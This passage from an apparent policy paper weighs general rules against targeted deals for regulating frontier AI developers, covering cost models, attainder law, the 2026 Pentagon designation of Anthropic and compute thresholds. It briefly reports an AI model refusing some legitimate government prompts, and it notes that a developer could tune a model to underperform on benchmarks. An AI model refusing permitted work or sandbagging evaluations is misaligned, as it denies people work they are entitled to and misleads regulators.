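Thompson and Verdier also consider whether strong states simply prefer to negotiate with weaker ones separately. They accept that this happens, particularly in investment, but reply that if strong states always preferred it, they would never negotiate with weaker ones as a group, and they often do. Verdier (2008) had argued in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that bilateral diplomacy can be an efficient part of a multilateral regime.

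### How often officials apply the law

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asks when lawmakers should settle what a law requires. They can settle it before anyone acts by writing a rule, such as a speed limit, or they can write a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, and leave a court or regulator to settle it afterwards by judging what someone did. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to use because each person has to work out what the standard means and each judge has to apply it.

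The better choice therefore depends on how often the same situation comes up. If it arises thousands of times, studying it once in advance saves much later work. If it arises once in ten years, writing a detailed rule for it is mostly wasted effort, and officials would do better to decide the case when it comes. Kaplow adds that a rule makes it easier for people to find out what the law requires, so they are more likely to behave as it intends.

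Kaplow's standards are generic rather than targeted, since a duty to take reasonable care binds everyone in the same words. They resemble bilateral agreements only in requiring officials to do new work for each case, so his argument applies to agreements by analogy. The frequency in his argument is how often a rule applies, not how many companies it covers. If five developers each release six models a year, a rule about testing before release applies thirty times a year. A detailed rule could therefore be worth writing even for five developers, unless each release raises a new problem that the rule's drafters did not foresee.

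*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to frontier AI, with new problems as its main concern. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, under close oversight, and moving towards detailed rules later. Their reasons are that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and regulators have limited expertise and information. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at prescribing those practices in detail.

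They think a good detailed rule would be expensive to write now and soon out of date. A broad principle is much cheaper to write and can still cover every developer. But someone then has to decide what the principle requires of each company, which costs about as much per company as negotiating might.

### The break-even number

The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers. It adapts Thompson and Verdier's trade-off, which concerns inducing states, to regulating companies. They allow for part of this change, noting that their model would still work if the founder threatened sanctions instead of offering payments.

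Let F be the cost of writing a rule, t the cost of making one agreement, and d the loss per company from treating different companies alike. With n companies, the rule costs F + nd and the agreements cost nt. The rule is cheaper when

n > F/(t − d), provided that t is greater than d.

If F is 10, t is 3 and d is 0.5, the break-even number is 10/2.5, or four companies.

| Companies | One rule (10 + 0.5n) | Separate agreements (3n) | Cheaper |
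|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 9 | Agreements |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | Rule |

If t is no greater than d, agreements are cheaper for any number of companies, because each company loses at least as much under a uniform rule as an agreement with it would cost. The break-even number is also very sensitive to the gap between t and d. Raising d from 0.5 to 2 moves it from four companies to ten, while leaving d at 0.5 and cutting t to 1 moves it to twenty. An official who was slightly wrong about either figure could easily choose the more expensive instrument.

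The loss d means something slightly different for companies than for states. Thompson and Verdier's surplus is money that the founder loses and the members gain, so it is not a loss to the whole group. Imposing the same duty on all developers can cause real waste, for instance when a company with a harmless model has to run expensive tests. Alternatively, the regulator may keep the duty light enough for the weakest company and get less safety from the others. The loss per company also need not stay constant. In the treaty example, adding the fifth state raised the common payment from 5 to 9 for everyone, and one very unusual developer could have a similar effect on a rule.

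Estimates of t from real negotiations are rare. One comes from Project XL, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1995 to negotiate environmental requirements with individual facilities. *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (Blackman and Mazurek, 1999) surveyed 11 of these projects and found fixed costs averaging more than $450,000 per firm. The final report on the research, *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL* (Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues), divides an average of $460,000 into $350,000 for the facility and $110,000 for the EPA's regional office. Little public information was available on costs at EPA headquarters.

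About half of the costs came from dealing with the EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Negotiations with local stakeholders, which critics had expected to be the expensive part, accounted for only about a fifth. Participants complained most about unclear guidelines and poor coordination between EPA offices. A better-organised agency could therefore have made agreements more cheaply, so the cost of an agreement is partly under the government's control.

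How expensive a project was depended largely on how complex its proposal was. Every high-cost project asked either to cover several facilities or to change its production without a new air permit each time. This is a problem for the break-even formula, which treats t and d as independent, because the companies that a uniform rule fits worst may also need the most complicated agreements. In those cases, t and d would both be high.

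The result also depends on whose costs the official counts. Suppose a rule would cost $4.6 million to write (also an invented figure) and would cause no loss from uniform treatment. At $460,000 per agreement, the break-even number is ten companies. If the government ignores the companies' costs and counts only the $110,000 for its regional office, the break-even number rises to about 42. Factory permits in the 1990s are only a rough guide to frontier AI. The company's share of $350,000 would be trivial for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a system, while a government might find it hard to spare the few staff who could judge a model.

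### Renegotiation, hidden information and entry

AI changes quickly, so an agreement may need new terms within a year or two. If each agreement in the example is renegotiated three times at a cost of 1 each time, t rises from 3 to 6 and the break-even number of companies falls to just under two. Rules go out of date too, and if the government has to rewrite the rule once at full cost, F rises to 20 and the rule is again cheaper only from the fourth company. Two parties can probably change an agreement faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and an outdated rule adds to d for as long as it stays in force.

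So far the founder has known what joining would cost each state. The case for a rule is stronger when the founder does not know. Thompson and Verdier reason that every state will then claim high costs to get a larger payment. Bilateral deals would give every state the largest payment and still require negotiating with each one, so the founder does better to offer all of them the same treaty and let each decide whether to join. Thompson and Verdier compare this with Harstad's (2007) finding that states delay revealing what they want when they expect individual terms, which makes negotiations longer.

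Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, study a regulator with the same problem, using bank capital requirements as their example. The regulator can announce a requirement in advance, or it can first watch what banks do and then set one requirement for all of them. Watching many small banks is informative because no single bank can affect the result by pretending. But a single large bank may deliberately hold little capital, expecting a later increase to cost so much that the regulator will not insist on it, and announcing the requirement in advance prevents this.

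They say that most real industries lie between these two cases, and that a regulator can often learn something useful even from a bank that is behaving strategically. Their model also imposes the same requirement on every bank, so it applies to individual agreements only by analogy. Still, it suggests the opposite of the break-even formula, which favours agreements when there are few companies, because a few large companies are also the most able to mislead the official negotiating with them. Officials can reduce this problem by inspecting the companies and testing models themselves, which is easier with three companies than with three hundred but still adds to t.

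The entry of new companies also strengthens the case for a rule, because n should include every company that the rule will cover while it is in force. With the original numbers, agreements are cheaper for three companies. If two more enter, the rule costs 12.5 and five agreements cost 15, so officials who counted only today's companies would have wrongly chosen agreements. The formula also leaves out any harm that a new developer causes before the government has made an agreement with it. However, new developers may work quite differently from existing ones, in which case a rule written for the existing ones would fit them less well.

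Agreements can affect the number of companies in an industry. Krupnick and colleagues found that nearly all the firms in their sample were relatively large, probably because small ones could not afford to take part. They also modelled an industry of two firms in which one gets a tailored agreement that lowers its costs. That firm takes sales from its rival, and if it was the less efficient of the two, the rival can lose more than the favoured firm gains. They warn that favouring efficient market leaders could instead drive smaller competitors out of the market.

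### When one company's terms become the next company's demand

The formula treats each agreement as separate, but a company that hears of a rival's concession will ask for the same. Trade negotiators formalised this as most-favoured-nation status, which automatically gives a country any lower tariff that its partner grants to another country. Thompson and Verdier think this made countries more willing to sign bilateral deals, because they didn't have to fear that a later partner would get better terms.

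In Project XL, the spread of terms could have the opposite effect. Krupnick and colleagues expect fewer firms to negotiate if others can get the same terms without paying for the negotiation, just as firms invest less in a new product when rivals can copy it. Free copying rewards companies that wait, unlike most-favoured-nation treatment, which protects countries that sign early. A regulator that expects every concession to spread will also concede less, so its agreements will fit each company less well.

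If every concession spreads, all the agreements end up with the same terms. The government then bears both the loss from uniform treatment and the cost of negotiating, so n agreements cost n(t + d), or 3.5n with the original numbers. The rule now becomes cheaper at the fourth company, when it costs 12 and the agreements cost 14. Confidential terms would slow the spread. Thompson and Verdier suggest that a treaty's founder can make concessions more privately through separate deals, which can spare it from justifying each one to the other members.

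Shared terms also save work because officials can reuse the text of the first agreement, as they do with investment treaties. If the first agreement costs 3 and each later one costs 1, the break-even number rises from four to sixteen when the terms are still fitted to each company, but only to eight when every company signs the same document.

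## Equal treatment and the legal limits on naming a target

General rules also make it harder for officials to reward companies they like and punish companies they don't, a benefit that a comparison of costs leaves out. Philosophers and judges made this argument long before AI, and some countries have written a version of it into their constitutions.

### The case for general law

Fuller (1964), in *The Morality of Law*, invents a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. His first failure is to have no rules at all. He decides each dispute as it comes up, hoping that principles will emerge, but his subjects can find no pattern in his decisions. Fuller thought something similar had happened at two American agencies, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had decided matters case by case and never arrived at clear standards. An AI regulator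 that starts with individual agreements, intending to write rules once it knows more, takes the same risk.

Fuller asks only that there be rules of some kind, and treats the idea that laws should contain no proper names as a separate principle of fairness. Hayek (1960) asks for more in *The Constitution of Liberty*, arguing that a person who obeys a general rule is not obeying another person's will, because the lawmaker did not know whom the rule would affect. In frontier AI, lawmakers know almost exactly whom a rule will affect, and anyone drafting a law for developers above 10²⁶ FLOP could probably list the companies from memory. The only companies they cannot identify are later entrants, so most of the protection Hayek had in mind depends on the rule also covering companies that do not exist yet.

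Justice Robert Jackson gave a more political argument in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). Officials who have to impose a burden on everyone risk losing the next election, which they can avoid if they may pick out a few people to bear it. This electoral protection is also weak for AI developers, because five or ten firms have hardly any votes. But a general rule meant to hurt one critic would also burden the developers that officials favour, and those developers would complain.

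Individual deals remove even that check. An official who negotiates separately with each developer can offer a contract or a light testing schedule to one and withhold it from another, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reason was safety or the developer's loyalty. A company that knows this may avoid criticizing a policy it thinks is dangerous, even without being threatened.

### Unlike cases and disguised targets

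The oldest reply is that equal treatment means treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. If only one developer has a model that can break into banks, giving that developer heavier duties is not favouritism. Hayek accepted that laws have to classify people, but his test was whether people inside and outside the class would both see the distinction as justified. A class whose only member objects to the distinction can hardly ever pass that test.

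Lawmakers can also draft a general rule that burdens or favours a single target. In the early twentieth century, Germany charged a lower tariff on brown or dappled cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for a month each year above 800 metres. The text named no country, but it let Germany favour Swiss cattle without giving the same rate to every country entitled to most-favoured-nation treatment. A legislature could single out an AI developer in the same way by combining a compute threshold, a revenue figure and an unusual corporate form. Such a law might formally pass the new-entrant test, since a rival could in theory come to fit the description, but it would give the targeted company no more protection than an order that named it.

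### Bills of attainder

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, which the English Parliament used to condemn named people, sometimes to death, without a trial. The Supreme Court defines a bill of attainder as a law that determines guilt and punishes an identifiable person without the protections of a judicial trial. A law may therefore name its target as long as it does not punish that target.

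Courts use three tests to decide whether a law imposes punishment. Under the historical test, judges compare the burden with traditional punishments such as imprisonment, banishment, confiscation and exclusion from an occupation. Under the functional test, they consider whether the burden, given its type and severity, reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment. Under the motivational test, they search the legislative record for an intent to punish. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee had judged subversive.

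In four later disputes, courts upheld laws in which Congress had named its target. The Supreme Court decided the attainder question in one, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided it in the other three.

| Case | Measure | Holding on attainder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) | A 1974 law gave a federal agency custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes | Not an attainder | Congress wanted to preserve the records, and only Nixon's were in immediate danger |
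| *BellSouth v. FCC* (two decisions, 1998) | A 1996 law restricted electronic publishing and long-distance service by 20 named Bell telephone companies | Not an attainder | The companies controlled local networks and could have used them against competitors |
| *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018) | A 2017 law barred federal agencies from using the Russian company's products | Not an attainder | Congress was protecting government computers, and the company remained free to sell to everyone else |
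| *TikTok v. Garland* (2024) | A 2024 law made it illegal to distribute TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it | Not an attainder | Congress wanted to end Chinese control of the app, and a sale would satisfy the law |

Nixon argued that Congress should have written a law for all presidents. The Court answered that almost any burdened group can argue that a law could have covered more people, and that accepting this argument would cripple legislation. It called Nixon a "legitimate class of one" because earlier presidents' papers were already in libraries, while Nixon had made an agreement that provided for the eventual destruction of his tapes.

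The situation in *BellSouth* is more like that of frontier AI, because Congress listed a whole group of companies with something in common. The companies could still publish electronically through separate affiliates and sell long-distance service in their own regions once they had opened their local networks to rivals. The D.C. Circuit saw these conditions as economic regulation. In *Kaspersky*, the court did not require Congress to find the least burdensome solution or to deal with every risky supplier at once.

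The TikTok law also lets the president designate other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary, after public notice and a report to Congress. Under the new-entrant test, this part is targeted too, despite its general wording. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok provisions against a free-speech challenge in January 2025, without considering attainder. It thought that TikTok's size, data collection and exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently, and warned that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis.

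Legislatures sometimes lose these cases. After an accident shut down a nuclear reactor in 2000, New York passed a law forbidding the owner, Consolidated Edison, to charge its customers for the costs of the shutdown. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), another federal appeals court held that the law punished the company for past fault and struck it down. A law that fined a named AI developer for an earlier accident would run a similar risk. A law that barred agencies from buying the developer's models would probably survive if the record showed a genuine security reason.

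### Single-case laws in Germany

Article 19(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a law that restricts a basic right to apply generally and not merely to a single case. The text looks stricter than the American ban because a challenger does not have to prove punishment, but the Federal Constitutional Court has read it leniently. In its 1969 *Lex Rheinstahl* decision, the Court accepted a law on worker representation that was nicknamed after one company, because its wording was abstract enough to cover further cases. The Court has also accepted laws for a single case when only one case of the kind exists and there are good reasons to regulate it. Lawmakers violate Article 19(1) when they arbitrarily pick one case out of several similar ones.

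In its 2016 judgment on the nuclear phase-out, the Court considered a law that set closing dates for a small industry's 17 reactors, each listed by name. It rejected the objection that this was a single-case law. By similar reasoning, a German law could probably list every frontier developer, but a law that named one and spared similar rivals would need a good explanation. An American developer might have trouble bringing a constitutional complaint in its own name, because Article 19(3) extends basic rights to domestic companies.

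### Looser limits on officials

Both provisions restrain legislatures. American courts have generally refused to apply the attainder ban to the executive, and German authorities routinely issue orders to individual companies under powers granted by general laws. Granting a licence or ordering a recall requires naming someone. If legislatures write generic AI laws while executives make deals and designations, the difference may therefore reflect what each is allowed to do rather than what each prefers.

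American officials still need legal authority for what they do, and their reasons have to fit the evidence. They must usually give notice before they take away a protected interest, and they may not retaliate for speech. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection limits them a little further. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, when it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. But this kind of claim fails if officials had any rational reason for the difference in treatment.

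Officials have the most freedom when they act as customers, because a government may generally choose its suppliers and set the terms of purchase. But the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that officials may not end a contract merely because the contractor criticised them. Courts balance the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well.

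### The supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. No American company had received this designation before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Department had used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused,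 he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal paperwork, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The 2018 statute provides for review directly in the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The table combines the San Francisco judge's account with the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

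| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both announcements | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
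| Retaliation claim | Accepted | Rejected |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin read it as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. The memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Department has deployed it. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim and also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

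The memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She pointed out that on 4 March, after the designation had been signed, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from a few days earlier that the Chinese company Hesai was entitled to such a chance before the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company". She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

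### The government's case

The government did better in Washington, under a more broadly worded statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department "reasonably feared" a change in Claude's design that would block tasks the Department considers authorised and necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

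The worry about unreliable software has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Judge Lin found no sign of malice and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military that discovers a refusal during an operation has no time to change supplier. It also can't easily find every restriction beforehand by inspecting the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. The Department also argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with cases where Anthropic is a subcontractor and another company brings Claude into a military system.

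The designation legally covered less than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Department. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

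The problem with these arguments is that most apply to every developer. Lin found that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that only Anthropic's questions and public objections set it apart. The D.C. Circuit could reply that Anthropic had refused terms the Department considered necessary, which is a real difference between suppliers. But Anthropic refused openly, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the 2018 statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

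The more broadly courts read the statute, the more companies officials could target. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product. Nearly every software supplier controls what its product will do. Anthropic argues that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now presumptively reaches every government contractor. If that is right, officials could target almost any supplier they distrust, and the statute's text would do little to stop them from targeting a critic.

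The two rulings are partly compatible. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she was applying a different statute, but the courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated and whether it owed Anthropic a hearing. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the Department, but the designation does not exclude Anthropic from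 the rest of the government.

### Retaliation as a cost of targeted powers

The break-even formula leaves out retaliation and the fear of it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working at AI companies wrote that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI risks. These statements come from interested parties in a lawsuit, and they are better evidence that people are worried than that anyone has stopped speaking. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls for regulation of all American frontier developers.

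Ball and Ramakrishnan think a regulator's chief task for now is to find out more about frontier AI. If they are right, the regulator depends on developers to admit what their models cannot safely do, and their silence would seriously hinder it. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered Claude not yet reliable enough for them. Every rival in an industry of five to ten firms will have followed the case, and one with similar doubts might now keep them to itself.

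Targeted powers also make an innocent motive hard to prove. Even if Hegseth's only concern was reliability, he had singled out a company that had just criticised him, so two courts had to work out why, and they reached different answers. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models raises the same question. A rule that also burdened the company's rivals would have been much harder to mistake for revenge.

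The Department already had such a rule. Hegseth's January instruction put the same "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the Department could have turned Anthropic away like any other supplier that refused it. Anthropic had offered to help the Department move to a competitor. The designation mainly added control over subcontractors, and the Department could probably have gained much of that control by requiring its contractors to use only AI models whose developers accept the clause. That requirement would also have covered any developer that later refused the clause.

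## Compute thresholds as general rules

Most general rules for frontier AI use a training compute threshold to determine which models they cover. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, but support using it largely because better measures are harder to obtain in time.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

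The argument begins with scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. More compute tends to lower the loss, a lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. Each of these links is imperfect, so the overall connection between compute and harm is weaker than any one of them.

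A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve chips and plan a budget. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A law can therefore use the compute estimate to require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A developer could tune a model to do badly on one test while keeping most of its capability, but cutting compute without improving the training method usually produces a weaker model.

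Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the model's design or data. Governments have made little use of such checks so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' self-reported figures.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. A university laboratory is unlikely to spend that much. But the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers less wealthy developers.

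### Estimating a model's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Alternatively, it can work from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, the approximation is

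C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that the model learns) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

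6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only 38% of 10²⁶, the threshold in California and New York. A model of the same size would cross the lower threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the higher one after about 41 trillion. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models P should count only the parameters used.

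The Commission allows an error margin of 30%. This makes no difference for Llama, but a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to providers of open-source models with systemic risk. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt its provider either, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

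A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends. Up to this point, the Act is a generic instrument, because no official has to choose which company the rule applies to.

The provider may then argue that its model is an exception. According to the guidelines, it can do this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the provider. Safeguards don't justify an exemption, because the Commission thinks a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission intends to refuse, it must first show the provider a draft decision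 and let the provider respond. If it accepts the argument, it can reverse that decision when the facts change.

Lawyers may also disagree about what the provider has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. On that reading, a provider could concede that its model is among the most capable and still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for this argument if it does not rest on safeguards.

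The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. The Commission's earlier explanation, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says that a less advanced model might pose systemic risk through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding (the software around a model that, for example, lets it use tools). A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

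Designation is a targeted instrument inside a generic law. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin only once the provider learns of the decision. A provider whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties from that moment, even if it never notifies anyone.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model trained on biological data with about 10²⁴ FLOP, despite its low compute. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used a general rule for similar models, setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure about such a rule. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories. Researchers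 also have less evidence that compute predicts capability in biology. Designating a single model avoids covering all those laboratories, but an official has to notice the model first.

The duties have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market at that point into compliance. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It still has to decide which providers to examine first. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, urges regulators to concentrate on the few providers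 with the most capable models. If the Commission enforced a general rule this way, the rule would cover every provider above the threshold but put much pressure on only a few.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents and publish information about each new frontier model. Those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures.

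| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Individual decisions about coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption | None | The Commission can accept a provider's rebuttal or designate a model below the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million brings extra duties | None, though officials choose which breaches to pursue |
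| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million brings extra duties | The register records who qualifies, and officials choose which breaches to pursue |

SB 53 is closer to a pure general rule than the AI Act. A developer cannot exempt a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by arguing that it is harmless, and officials cannot add a dangerous model trained with less. Neither ESM3 nor Llama 3.1 405B meets the threshold, whatever their capabilities. This protects developers from arbitrary treatment, but only the legislature can correct mistakes. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether lawmakers should change the definitions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published before the legislature passed SB 53, advised governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

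The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue can be a poor guide to what a developer can afford. A laboratory with little revenue could use billions raised from investors to train a frontier model and still avoid the heavier duties.

### How many models cross the thresholds

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates put a few others above that level, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and none was known to exceed 10²⁶.

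Both counts are now out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute of published models, counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. It also estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, exceeded 10²⁶. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months. Precise counts are difficult because many developers no longer publish their compute.

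*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. These are 90% confidence intervals, and they are wide because investment and growth are uncertain. Even the lower figures are far above the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted, partly because each firm can train several models.

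A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated because training compute grows so fast. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds equals about 20 months of growth. In 2024, they placed frontier models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Two more years of fourfold growth would multiply those figures by 16, putting the frontier above both legal thresholds.

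In Europe, an outdated threshold could turn a general rule into a long series of individual decisions. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced models, which becomes easier for a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP as the frontier advances. If dozens of providers make this argument, the Commission has to read each file and give each provider a reasoned answer.

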